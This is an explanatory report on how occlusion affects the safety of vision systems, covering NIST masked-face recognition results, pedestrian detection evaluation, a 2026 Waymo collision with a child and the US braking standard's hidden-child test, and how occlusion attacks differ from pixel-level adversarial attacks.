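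At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of bare faces. This rate rose to about 5% with the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face. Other algorithms wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of bare faces but failed on 20 to 50% of masked faces in the July report and 10 to 40% in the November report.

Out of 10,000 honest travellers, the best algorithms would wrongly reject 30 if their faces were bare and 500 if they wore masks. A less tolerant algorithm would reject fewer than 100 with bare faces but between 1,000 and 4,000 with masks. If an officer needed two minutes to check each rejected person by hand, masks would add almost 16 hours of work with the best algorithms. With the worst of the less tolerant algorithms, checking everyone rejected in masks would take over 130 hours. Ordinarily, many of these people could try again, because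 a second photo may catch a better head position or expression. Ngan and colleagues warn that this may not help with masks if the algorithm fails on masked faces systematically.

In an October talk, Ngan (2020) showed an algorithm whose false non-match rate rose from 1% to 43% when people wore ordinary masks. An operator could not have predicted this from the algorithm's accuracy on unmasked faces.

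Some developers improved quickly. One went from rejecting 43% of masked faces before March 2020 to 5% in July, and the median algorithm submitted after mid-March made about 25% fewer errors on masked faces than the earlier median. The best accuracy barely improved, since the best older algorithms were still among the most accurate in November. NIST judged that algorithms then recognized masked faces about as well as they had recognized bare faces in mid-2017.

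### Height, shape and colour

The false non-match rate depended heavily on how much of the nose the mask covered. The table shows how many times higher the rate was for masked faces than for bare faces, for the median algorithm in each group.

| Top edge of the mask | Submitted before mid-March 2020 | Submitted later |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | about 10 times | about 6 times |
| Over the nose, as usually worn | about 25 times | about 20 times |
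| Near the eyes | about 36 times | about 30 times |

NIST included the lowest mask position because a border officer could ask travellers to pull their masks down for a moment. With the newer median algorithm, lowering the mask would avoid about 70% of the wrongful rejections that a normally worn mask causes. But with only the mouth and chin covered, there would still be six times as many wrongful rejections as with a bare face.

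Masks as wide as the face caused about 1.5 times as many false non-matches as rounder N95-type masks, and about twice as many with the older algorithms. This is expected, because wide masks usually cover more of the face. Many algorithms also made more errors with black and red masks than with light-blue and white ones, and NIST does not know why. Masks of the same shape hide the same part of the face whatever their colour, so this difference must come from the mask's appearance rather than from lost information.

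### When both photos show a mask

When the new photo showed a masked face and the reference portrait was unmasked, the mask usually reduced false matches between strangers slightly, by less than half in most cases. So, as expected, an ordinary mask does not help with impersonation unless the system's owner lowers the match threshold to admit masked people.

When NIST's software instead drew masks on both photos, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold as they did with bare faces. Both photos might show masks if an airport photographed a masked passenger at check-in and used that picture to recognise them, still masked, at the gate. If 10,000 people each tried to pass as someone else, a system set to one false match in 100,000 would be expected to admit an average of 0.1 people with bare faces, but between one and ten with masks in both pictures.

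Many algorithms also wrongly rejected fewer people when both photos were masked than when only one was. A plausible cause of both changes is that two masked faces share a large area that looks alike, which raises their similarity score whether or not they belong to the same person. Raising the threshold for such pairs would reduce the false matches, but the system would first have to detect the masks. The increase in false matches is avoidable, since two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rate roughly constant whichever photos were masked.

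### Real masks and newer results

Ngan and colleagues used software to draw masks on finished photos instead of photographing people in real ones. They list this as a limitation of both reports because real masks could affect a photo in ways that digital ones cannot. A digital mask follows the outline of each face, whereas a factory-made one may gape or slip. A dark mask reflects little light, so a camera with automatic exposure may brighten the picture until the area around the eyes is washed out, and a white mask may have the opposite effect. Some cameras might not focus on a masked face at all.

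The masks also had no pattern. The July report lists logos, text and masks advertised to thwart face recognition among the things NIST did not test. NIST's plain shapes are even less like the printed masks and eyeglasses that attackers have optimised against a model. The travellers were cooperating with the camera, and NIST tested only one-to-one comparisons. It did not study glasses or differences between demographic groups.

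Two works from 2021 compared digital and real masks directly, using the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. In *The Effect of Wearing a Face Mask on Face Image Quality*, that rate was 59% lower with digital masks than with real ones for ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, and 41% lower for a commercial system.

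*Masked Face Recognition* (2021) compared software with human experts and found that the gap between real and digital masks varied by network. VGGFace had an equal error rate of 18.9% with real masks and 7.7% with digital ones, while SphereFace's rates were almost the same (15.6% and 15.4%). According to the study, digital masks reproduce shadows and reflections badly. Human experts also found digital masks easier, so the difference isn't limited to neural networks. NIST's figures probably understate the harm from real masks, but no single correction factor would fit every algorithm.

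NIST kept the masked test open after 2020, and developers had made 263 submissions by December 2023. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary by the participating company Neurotechnology, gives what appear to be the newest public results, from that month. The best algorithm wrongly rejected 0.60% of masked faces and 0.13% of unmasked ones. These rates are much lower than in 2020, even though the test allowed only one false match in a million, a limit ten times stricter. The comparison is rough because the 0.60% may not refer to the largest mask, which produced the 5% error rate in 2020. Still, a mask multiplied the best algorithms' errors by between four and five, down from about 17 for the largest mask in 2020.

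The masks in that test were still digital. There has been little sign of a third report. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* page, updated in March 2025, still presented the November 2020 report as its published work on masks. NIST then closed its face tests until September 2025 to replace its computers and introduce new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). How well the strongest current algorithms perform on real masks, in tests as large as NIST's, therefore remains unclear.

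### Comparing only what is visible

Most academic methods either ignore the covered part of the face, change how they compare faces when they detect a mask, or try to restore what is hidden.

Abdullah (2026), in *PLGSA-Transformer*, used only the periocular region, the area around the eyes and eyebrows. The method uses 28 landmarks to crop each photo to that region, and a map of their positions directs the network's attention towards them. In a test on 858 people, each with a masked and an unmasked photo, it accepted 834 of the 858 genuine pairs (97.2%) and rejected all 858 pairs of different people.

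On a harder test, which required finding each masked person in a gallery of all 858, the system ranked the right person first only 78.0% of the time and in the top five 96.0% of the time. In several of the published errors, the wrong person's similarity score was above 0.8, and in one it was 0.94. The verification test accepted anything above about 0.65, so these wrong matches would have passed. The perfect record on 858 pairs of different people is therefore mostly a result of which pairs the test included. Even if the pairs had been representative, zero errors in 858 trials would only show that the false match rate is probably below about 0.35%, a limit hundreds of times higher than the rate at which NIST compares algorithms.

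Abdullah also let the threshold vary with the estimated amount of occlusion, so that more heavily covered faces would need a less exact match. In practice the thresholds hardly varied, and all ended up 3 to 4% looser than the standard one. Most people in the dataset had photos with only one kind of mask, and the training labels recorded only whether a mask was present, so the network gave every masked face nearly the same occlusion score. If the idea worked as intended, an impostor could get a more lenient comparison by covering more of the face.

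### Choosing the comparison by mask state

Ignoring the lower face wastes information when a person isn't wearing a mask. NIST's November report sketched a system that first checks for a mask and then compares either whole faces or only the area around the eyes. *MGFace* (Che, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) implements a version of this for searching a gallery.

One method adds a small mask classifier to an existing recognition network. If the classifier detects no mask, the system compares whole-face templates as usual. If it detects a mask, the system first uses those templates to select the 100 most similar people in the gallery. It then divides each face into a coarse grid, compares only the upper cells with the corresponding cells of each candidate's face, and reorders the candidates by average similarity.

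With FaceNet, an older recognition network, ordinary comparison ranked the right person first for 95.62% of bare faces but only 59.47% of masked ones. MGFace chooses the comparison method based on whether a face is masked, which raised accuracy on masked faces to 70.24% and left accuracy on bare faces almost unchanged at 95.61%. An earlier method that compared patches of every face, masked or not, reached 68.89% on masked faces, but it took over 20 times as long and was slightly less accurate on bare faces. Even with MGFace, accuracy was still 25 points lower on masked faces than on bare ones.

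Extending the shortlist from 100 to 500 candidates improved accuracy on the combined set of bare and masked faces by only 0.05 points, so the right person seldom seems to be missing from it. The remaining errors more likely occur because this network gets too little identifying information from the upper half of the face. All the masks were digital, and the fixed crop assumes that the occluder covers the lower face. If someone wore sunglasses, the system would compare the part of the face that is hidden.

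### Restoring the hidden part

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MoDE*, filled in the hidden region before the comparison. They used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. After each step, their method restores the original pixels in the visible part of the face, with noise added to match that step, and keeps the generated pixels only in the hidden part. It also repeats each step several times so that the new nose and mouth blend into the surrounding skin.

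The photo doesn't show the covered mouth, so the model generates a plausible one, which differs each time. Fan and colleagues therefore generate several versions and compute a template for each, as well as for the original covered photo. A small network assigns each version a weight, and the method adds up the weighted similarity scores. Accuracy stopped improving noticeably at four or five versions.

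They tested the method on digital masks and on two collections of real occlusions, one of 44 volunteers in masks and the other of 233 celebrities in photos from the web. The table shows how often ArcFace ranked the right person first.

| Photos | Occlusion | ArcFace alone | With MoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS1M | Digital masks | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| LFW | Digital masks | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| CelebA | Digital masks | 23.2% | 31.9% |
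| Volunteers | Real masks | 89.8% | 95.5% |
| Celebrities from the web | Real occlusions of various kinds | 22.0% | 22.5% |

The choice of photos matters a great deal. ArcFace did better on volunteers in real masks than on any of the sets with digital masks, but this does not show that real masks are easier, because the galleries differ in size and the photos in quality. The two works from 2021, by contrast, compared both kinds of mask within one experiment.

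The improvements on real occlusions are also less certain than those on digital masks. The percentages for the volunteers all match whole numbers of photos out of 88, which suggests that the test used 88 photos and that the gain was only five of them. On the web photos, where the occluders vary in position and shape, restoring the faces raised ArcFace's result by half a percentage point but lowered FaceNet's from 8.6% to 7.6%.

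## Why should a safety evaluation include natural occlusion?

Natural occlusion belongs in a safety evaluation because it is common and, on the road, can be deadly. An adversarial patch can only fool a detector where somebody has brought one, whereas cars pass parked vans, which can hide pedestrians, all the time. Vans may therefore cause more failures in total, even if a patch makes a detector fail more reliably.

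A failure can do far more harm in pedestrian detection than in face recognition. When face recognition rejects an honest traveller in a mask, the traveller usually just spends a few minutes with an officer. This can happen often, and with the largest digital masks, even the best algorithms in NIST's 2020 tests wrongly rejected about 5% of people. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, 6,272 pedestrians died in US traffic in 2019 and 76,000 were injured. In 65% of the deaths, the front of a car or other light vehicle struck the pedestrian. These figures do not show how many of the victims were hidden from view before the crash.

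Occlusion also tends to make each failure more dangerous. A person who steps out from behind a van comes into view late, when the car has little room left to brake.

### What an average hides

An overall miss rate can hide how often a detector misses occluded pedestrians. On KITTI, YOLOv8x missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. At those rates, in a test set of 900 fully visible pedestrians and 100 largely hidden ones, it would miss 27 people in each group, and its overall miss rate would be 5.4%.

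The overall miss rate can even fall while the detector gets worse at handling occlusion. If a new version misses 2% of the visible pedestrians and 33% of the hidden ones, it misses 51 people instead of 54. A developer who looked only at that rate would choose the new version.

A rare situation can still deserve its own test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to drop a braking test with a pedestrian standing still in the dark, arguing that such crashes are uncommon. NHTSA kept the test, replying that by the Alliance's own analysis, standing pedestrians accounted for about 5% of crashes on unlit roads at night, or 479 deaths between 2014 and 2021.

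### Sorting errors by cause and danger

An evaluation can report errors separately by cause and by how much they matter for safety, instead of giving one overall score. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this for the CityPersons dataset. The image labels record people's outlines and what the other pixels show, so software can work out what covers the rest of a pedestrian's bounding box.

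Feifel and colleagues treat a pedestrian as possibly occluded if that person's own pixels fill less than 60% of the full-body box. They sort the pedestrians into five groups:

- 364 whom the surroundings hide, such as cars, signs or plants, or whom the edge of the image cuts off
- 438 whom other pedestrians hide
- 130 whom both hide
- 348 who are clearly visible and near the car
- 1,269 who are clearly visible but farther away.

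"Near" means within about 22 metres. Feifel and colleagues calculated this as the distance a car needs to brake from 30 km/h, assuming very poor grip and adding a margin. At that distance, a person is about 190 pixels tall in these images.

They also divide false alarms into three kinds. Some boxes are centred on a real pedestrian but are the wrong size, and others are close to one but badly placed. The rest, called ghost detections, have no pedestrian nearby. Ghost detections are the most disruptive because they can make a car brake when nobody is there, while a second box around a real person does little harm.

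The researchers trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four network designs. The table gives the mean log-average miss rate for each design, first on the usual "reasonable" selection of pedestrians and then on those who are near and clearly visible. In the last column, only ghost detections count as false alarms.

| Network design | "Reasonable" pedestrians | Near and clearly visible | Near and clearly visible, ghosts only |
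|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |

FPN-ResNet-50 has the worst standard score but comes second in the last column, where its range of plausible values overlaps with the leader's. MDLA-UP-34 drops from second place to last. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the new order is uncertain too. But the standard score clearly reflects mostly people far from the car, who outnumber those nearby by more than three to one.

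The separate count also reveals failures that an average would hide. Seven of the 44 detectors missed a near, clearly visible pedestrian even at a confidence threshold of 0.01, which lets almost every box through. The highest miss rate among them was 0.29%, or one person out of 348. Finding as many of the near pedestrians as possible required a threshold at which even the best detector on this measure produced 0.48 ghost detections per image, or about one nonexistent pedestrian for every two images.

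Feifel and colleagues reserve the term "safety-critical" for people who are near and clearly visible, which excludes a child ten metres ahead whose legs are behind a car. They sort occluded pedestrians by cause, but they publish miss rates only for the two clearly visible groups. An evaluator could fill this gap by applying the same height limit to the occluded groups, since the full-body box shows a person's height even when the legs are hidden.

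### The Santa Monica collision

All these scores depend on some part of the pedestrian being in view. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had just come out from between stopped vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary account in March, based partly on video from the car and from a school's security camera.

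According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the collision happened at about 8:30 am, in clear weather and on a dry road. The Waymo car had dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

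NHTSA describes the scene differently in its investigation notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and other children nearby. The difference could affect how much warning the car had, because double-parked cars near a school in the morning suggest that children are getting out, whereas a queue at a stop sign may be ordinary traffic. The NTSB's account is probably the better guide to where the vehicles stood, because it came out later and draws on the video.

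According to Insurance Journal, Waymo says its car "immediately detected" the girl and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Based on its own model, Waymo also says a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. That would be a large difference, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph. But Waymo presumably assumed that the human driver was also travelling at 17 mph. If so, the comparison covers only how fast each reacts, and we still don't know whether a careful driver would have passed the queue more slowly.

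NHTSA opened its inquiry to examine that second point, whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published findings since. In September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary and did not give a probable cause.

### Recognising a person and expecting one

Partial and full occlusion pose different safety problems. If a child's head is visible above a bonnet, the detector has to recognise the child from the head alone, and its miss rate can measure how well it does. If the child is completely hidden, the detector has nothing to recognise, so the car can only slow down or leave more room in case somebody is there. The miss rate does not measure whether the car does this.

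If Waymo's account is correct, the car in the Santa Monica collision detected the girl as soon as she appeared but had too little distance left to stop. In that case, the collision was mainly a test of whether a car slows down for people it cannot yet see.

A simple calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. A car travelling at speed v that starts braking after a delay t, and then slows at a constant rate a, stops after a distance of

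d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose a child steps out 5 metres ahead of a car, the delay before braking is 0.35 seconds, and the car brakes at 0.9 g (about 8.8 metres per second squared). The delay and braking rate come from an industry calculation that NHTSA discusses in the Federal Register (2024). At 17 mph (7.6 metres per second), the car travels 2.7 metres before it brakes and 3.3 metres while braking, for a total of 5.9 metres (the parts are rounded). The table repeats the calculation for other speeds.

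| Speed when the child appears | Distance needed to stop | Result with the child 5 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.7 m | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | 4.9 m | Just stops in time |
| 17 mph | 5.9 m | Hits the child at 9 mph |
| 25 mph | 11.0 m | Hits the child at 23 mph |

Driving 2 mph slower turns a 9 mph collision into a near miss. This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the Santa Monica incident, because the distance at which the girl became visible is not public. Real brakes also take a moment to reach full force, which would add about 0.6 to 1.6 metres to the distances in the table.

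Better detection can shorten the delay before braking, but not the braking distance. At 17 mph, a car that braked with no delay would still need 3.3 metres to stop. If the child stepped out 3 metres ahead, the car could stop in time only if it had been approaching more slowly.

Recognising partly hidden people still helps when someone emerges from full occlusion. A child who measures 40 cm from front to back and walks at 5 km/h takes about 0.3 seconds to come fully into view. If the detector recognises the child only then, a car at 17 mph will have travelled another 2.2 metres.

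### The hidden child in the US braking standard

US law already requires one test with a hidden pedestrian. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. Most of its pedestrian tests use an adult dummy in plain view, but one uses a child dummy that comes out from behind parked cars.

1. Testers place two dummy cars in a row to the right of the test car's path, one metre apart and facing the same way as the test car.
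2. They set up a dummy the size of a six- or seven-year-old, 4 metres to the right of the path. It will cross one metre beyond the front of the farther dummy car, so the row of cars hides it from the approaching test car.
3. In daylight, the test car approaches at a constant speed, which the testers can choose freely between 10 and 50 km/h (6 to 31 mph). Nobody touches the brake.
4. The dummy walks out at 5 km/h with moving legs. The testers time it so that the middle of the car's front would hit it if the car did not brake.

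A car fails the test if it touches the dummy in any valid run. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to pass cars that succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA rejected both requests, according to the Federal Register.

Small changes in the layout can make the test much harder or easier. The original rule put the dummy cars one metre from the side of the test car. The Alliance calculated that a car 1.57 metres wide would then have about 0.35 seconds to notice the child and start braking. A rough calculation at 50 km/h gives the same result. The child takes 1.29 seconds to walk the 1.79 metres from the edge of the parked cars to the middle of the test car's path. To stop in time, the car must start braking about 13 metres before the crossing point, a distance it covers in 0.93 seconds at 50 km/h. That leaves roughly 0.35 seconds to notice the child.

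The rule also allowed the test car and the dummy cars to be slightly out of position. In the worst case, this brought the dummy cars 25 cm closer and, by the Alliance's calculation, left only 0.15 seconds. NHTSA agreed that this was stricter than it had intended. In November 2024 it changed the layout so that the dummy cars stand at least 2.2 metres from the middle of the test car's path, and farther away for very wide cars. By the same arithmetic, this gives a car at least 0.65 seconds if it stays on its path, and a little over half a second if it drifts 15 cm towards the dummy cars.

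The test measures how well a car reacts to a child who appears, but not whether the car would have slowed down beforehand, because the testers hold the speed constant from four seconds before the expected collision until the car gives a warning or brakes. Zoox, which develops driverless taxis, raised a related problem with another test in the standard, which checks that a car does not brake needlessly when it passes between two parked vehicles at 80 km/h. Zoox told NHTSA that its system might not drive that fast in such a place. NHTSA replied that if only the software limits the speed, the company must still certify the vehicle for every speed it can physically reach.

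Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for buyers, has a similar test in which a child dummy comes out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. The main difference is that Euro NCAP awards points towards a star rating, so a car that slows down but still hits the dummy can get some of the points, and a car with a poor result can still be sold. Under FMVSS No. 127, any contact is a failure, and carmakers must certify that their vehicles comply. Only about 65% of new vehicles met the tests for braking behind another vehicle in NHTSA's own rating programme, which also supports having a legal minimum.

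### A deadline that may move to 2031

Carmakers must comply with FMVSS No. 127 by 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers a year later. The Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the following month while the Department of Transportation reviewed the rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that on 23 March 2026 the department told the court it was preparing an amendment to give carmakers two more years.

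NHTSA published that proposal on 24 November 2026. It would move the main deadline to 1 September 2031 and the one for small manufacturers to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

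The agency justifies the delay by citing early tests of 2025 models, which did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The obstructed-child test takes place in daylight and at 50 km/h at most, so these results are weak evidence of whether current cars would pass it. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and especially puzzling while the same department is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars.

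### Can carmakers train for the test?

A carmaker knows the layout and the dummy's black torso, blue legs and blank face in advance. It could tune its system until the car reliably stops for this dummy, yet learn little about how the car would react to a real child in a yellow raincoat. The test also covers only one of the ways a child can emerge. In Santa Monica, the girl came from the left and crossed quickly, but the standard's only test with a pedestrian from the left uses an adult in full view.

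NHTSA has taken some precautions against this. The standard lets testers choose any speed in the range and doesn't specify how they drive the car before the test. When carmakers objected to this freedom, NHTSA explained in the Federal Register that it prevents them from designing a system that recognises the conditions before a test. The standard also requires automatic braking for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h whenever a collision is imminent, although no performance test checks this requirement.

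These precautions make it harder to build a car that behaves well only on a test track, but a carmaker can still tune its system to the dummy and the parked cars. NHTSA is limited in how much it can vary them, because US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, and a test that decides whether a car complies has to be repeatable. Many commenters asked for tests of more situations, including slower walkers and pedestrians crossing from both directions. NHTSA replied that it lacked the research to set requirements for them and called the current tests "a sound first step".

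A developer or an independent evaluator can use the legal test as a minimum and also vary which side the child comes from, the gap between the cars, the child's speed and clothing, and the light. Some of these variations should stay secret until the test. If a car stops every time in the published layout but often fails in the secret ones, its success probably comes more from preparation for the test than from a general ability to handle occlusion.

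## How does an occlusion attack differ from a pixel-level attack?

An occlusion attack changes how much of a person the camera can see, for example by moving a parked car that partly hides a child in a braking test. A pixel-level attack leaves the child in full view and changes the image's pixel values. In both cases someone searches for an input on which the model fails, but the changes they are allowed to make differ.

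### Small changes to every pixel

A colour image is a list of numbers, with three values (red, green and blue) for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Let x be the image, y the correct answer and f the model. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. A pixel-level attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, a single number for the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the three norms in common use:

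- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With a limit of 8, the attacker can alter every value in the image, but none by more than 8 steps.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It can stay small when many values change slightly.
- The l0 norm counts the pixels that changed and ignores by how much.

Suppose a grey image has four pixels and the attacker changes them by 3, 0, −4 and 0. The l∞ norm of this change is 4, the l2 norm is 5 and the l0 norm is 2.

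Attackers often solve the problem with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each value, the software works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves it a small step in that direction. It then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the process. Together, these tiny changes can be very effective. When Wu and colleagues attacked an undefended face recognition model this way, a limit of 8 steps was enough to reduce its accuracy from 98.94% to zero.

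### New content in one region

An occlusion attack replaces part of the image:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The mask m is 1 where the occluder covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and p is the occluder's content. The formula applies to each pixel separately. If an image pixel has the value 200 and the corresponding occluder pixel has the value 50, the result is 50 if the mask covers that pixel and 200 if it doesn't. *CertMask* (2025) uses this formula for a rectangle of known size that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with anything.

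The attacker again wants to maximise the loss, now L(f(x′), y). If p is fixed, for example as a uniform grey, the attacker chooses only the region that this plain occluder covers. A rectangle 100 pixels wide and 50 high has 21,875 possible positions in a 224 by 224 pixel image, few enough for a computer to try them all. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes an earlier attack that used everyday stickers and optimised only their position and rotation.

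If the attacker optimises p as well, the occluder becomes an adversarial patch. The same rectangle contains 15,000 colour values, too many to try every combination, so the attacker typically adjusts them step by step with PGD, as in a pixel-level attack.

Some attacks only partly fit the definition of a covered region. The attack in *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) learns the mask along with the pattern, and the mask can take values between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the patch and the original image are mixed equally, so the patch only partly hides the object. Point clouds need a different formula, because an attacker can delete points without putting anything in their place.

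### One image, two attacks

A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values. A pixel-level attack might change every value by 8 steps out of 255, while an occlusion attack might change only the values inside a 100 by 50 rectangle, but by 127.5 steps each, half of the scale. Wu and colleagues used the same rectangle size and limit to train face recognition models against occlusion.

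If all values are divided by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1, the first change has an l2 norm of (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12. The rectangle contains 15,000 values, so the second has a norm of 0.5 × √15,000, or about 61.

| Measure | 8 steps everywhere | 127.5 steps in a rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | 100% | about 10% |
| Largest change to one value | 8 of 255 | 127.5 of 255 |
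| l2 norm, on a scale from 0 to 1 | about 12 | about 61 |

The l2 norm measures how far the image has moved from the original. A small change in a well-chosen direction can do more damage than a large one in another direction, so the rectangle's larger l2 norm doesn't make it the stronger attack.

The two sets of allowed changes overlap, but neither contains the other. A change of 5 steps inside one rectangle is within both limits. However, the occlusion attacker cannot change the whole image by 8 steps, because that would affect pixels outside the rectangle, and the pixel-level attacker cannot change any value by 127.5 steps. Proof that a model withstands every attack in one set would therefore not cover most of the other set.

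A large enough l2 limit would cover both attacks. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, prove this for attacks that change a limited number of regions by a limited amount. In the example above, an l2 limit of 62 would be enough, but it would also allow a change of 40 steps to every value in the image, which neither attacker could make. A model might fail against such a change and still withstand every permitted rectangle.

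Keeping track of regions avoids some of this excess. Nakagawa and colleagues tried to prove, for individual images of digits, that no permitted patch could change a model's answer. Their best method, which limits the total change summed over regions, succeeded for up to 91% of the images. Existing methods, which allowed for changes spread over the whole image, reached at most 70%.

### Why scattered pixels are not an occluder

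The l0 norm seems closest to occlusion, because it limits how many pixels the attacker can change but not how much each one changes. A limit of 5,000 pixels would permit any content in the 100 by 50 rectangle. *Sparse-RS* (2020) treats patches as a special case of attacks on a small number of pixels.

But under the l0 norm, the attacker can also scatter those 5,000 pixels over the whole image. The number of ways to do this has more than 7,000 digits, while the rectangle has only 21,875 possible positions. Almost none of the scattered arrangements could be a physical object. If the photo shows an area 22 cm across, each pixel covers about a millimetre. The attacker would have to attach thousands of separate specks to a face and keep each one aligned with a pixel of the camera, and turning the head slightly would ruin the alignment.

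A physical cover is contiguous. It may have several pieces, such as a sticker on each cheek, but each piece covers a connected area of many pixels. This restriction can make an attack less effective. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) compared attacks that could change 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered or arranged in rows, columns, diagonals or square patches. Each model was attacked on 100 images, and the attacker could see only the model's outputs.

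Scattered pixels worked best on most of the six models. Against CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 16 scattered pixels produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer on 68% of images, compared with 50% for a square of 16 pixels. A likely reason is that CLIP divides the image into tiles, and scattered pixels can disturb more of them.

ALIGN, another image-and-text model, was more vulnerable to the square. A 4 by 4 patch, less than 0.02% of the image, caused a wrong answer on 99% of images, so grouping the changed pixels together doesn't always weaken an attack. Botocan and colleagues suspect that ALIGN's small 3 by 3 pixel image filters make it sensitive to compact changes. All these tests were digital, and a camera could easily fail to capture a 16-pixel detail.

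### Access to the file or to the scene

A pixel-level attacker usually needs access to the image file rather than the scene. Nakagawa and colleagues point out that making the same change physically would mean altering everything in the camera's view.

In an intermediate case, the attacker prints a slightly altered picture and shows it to a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found that a large fraction of such images still fooled a classifier when photographed with a phone. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, studied an attacker who controls the printing of ballots and adds faint noise to them. This attacker never touches the image file, but a scanner provides much more uniform conditions than a street.

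### Changes of view and light

A faint pattern has to survive printing and capture by a camera. In the ballot study, changes of at most 16 steps reduced two models to 0% accuracy on the digital files. After printing, scanning and removal of printing noise, both models read every altered mark correctly. Two other models improved only from 50% to between 54% and 58%, so printing is not a reliable defence.

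Distance can also weaken a pixel-level attack. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, altered whole pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 29% of the signs altered with one method and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect.

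The title is stronger than these results justify. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most signs even without an attack, so an attack could have little effect. In another test, against a traffic sign classifier, a coarser pattern worked better from farther away. Lu and colleagues suggest that coarse patterns remain visible at a distance while fine ones disappear.

Adversarial patches can use strong colours and large shapes, but they don't survive a change of view automatically. Attackers usually have to prepare for it with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of optimising a patch for one photo, the software maximises the average loss over many random versions:

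maximise the average over t of L(f(A(p, x, t)), y)

Here A pastes patch p into image x after a random transformation t, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. The attacker accepts a pattern that works less well in the ideal view so that it works in more views.

Yuan and Zhang (2026, *AdvScene*) tested printed patches designed to make a classifier give a particular wrong answer. They attached the patches to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and took an average of about 305 photos of each object. The patches succeeded in 45.3% of all photos. At distances under a metre, they succeeded in 62.6% of photos taken within 15 degrees of the front, but in only 0.2% of those taken from 45 degrees or more.

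The effect of angle is less simple than those figures suggest, because the patches succeeded in 66.9% of the most oblique photos taken from one to three metres away. The test used only seven objects, so the mix of objects may differ between conditions. In a larger simulated test, Yuan and Zhang found that patches had almost no effect away from the original view unless the attacker had prepared them for changes in view. Preparing for rotation, perspective and size helped most, while preparing only for blur or low camera quality helped very little.

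A plain occluder has no pattern that a change in lighting or distance could spoil, so a scarf hides the mouth in bright or dim light and from one metre or five. The occluder only has to stay between the camera and the part it hides, which is easier for a scarf than for a van that the camera is driving past.

### Visibility and the evidence that remains

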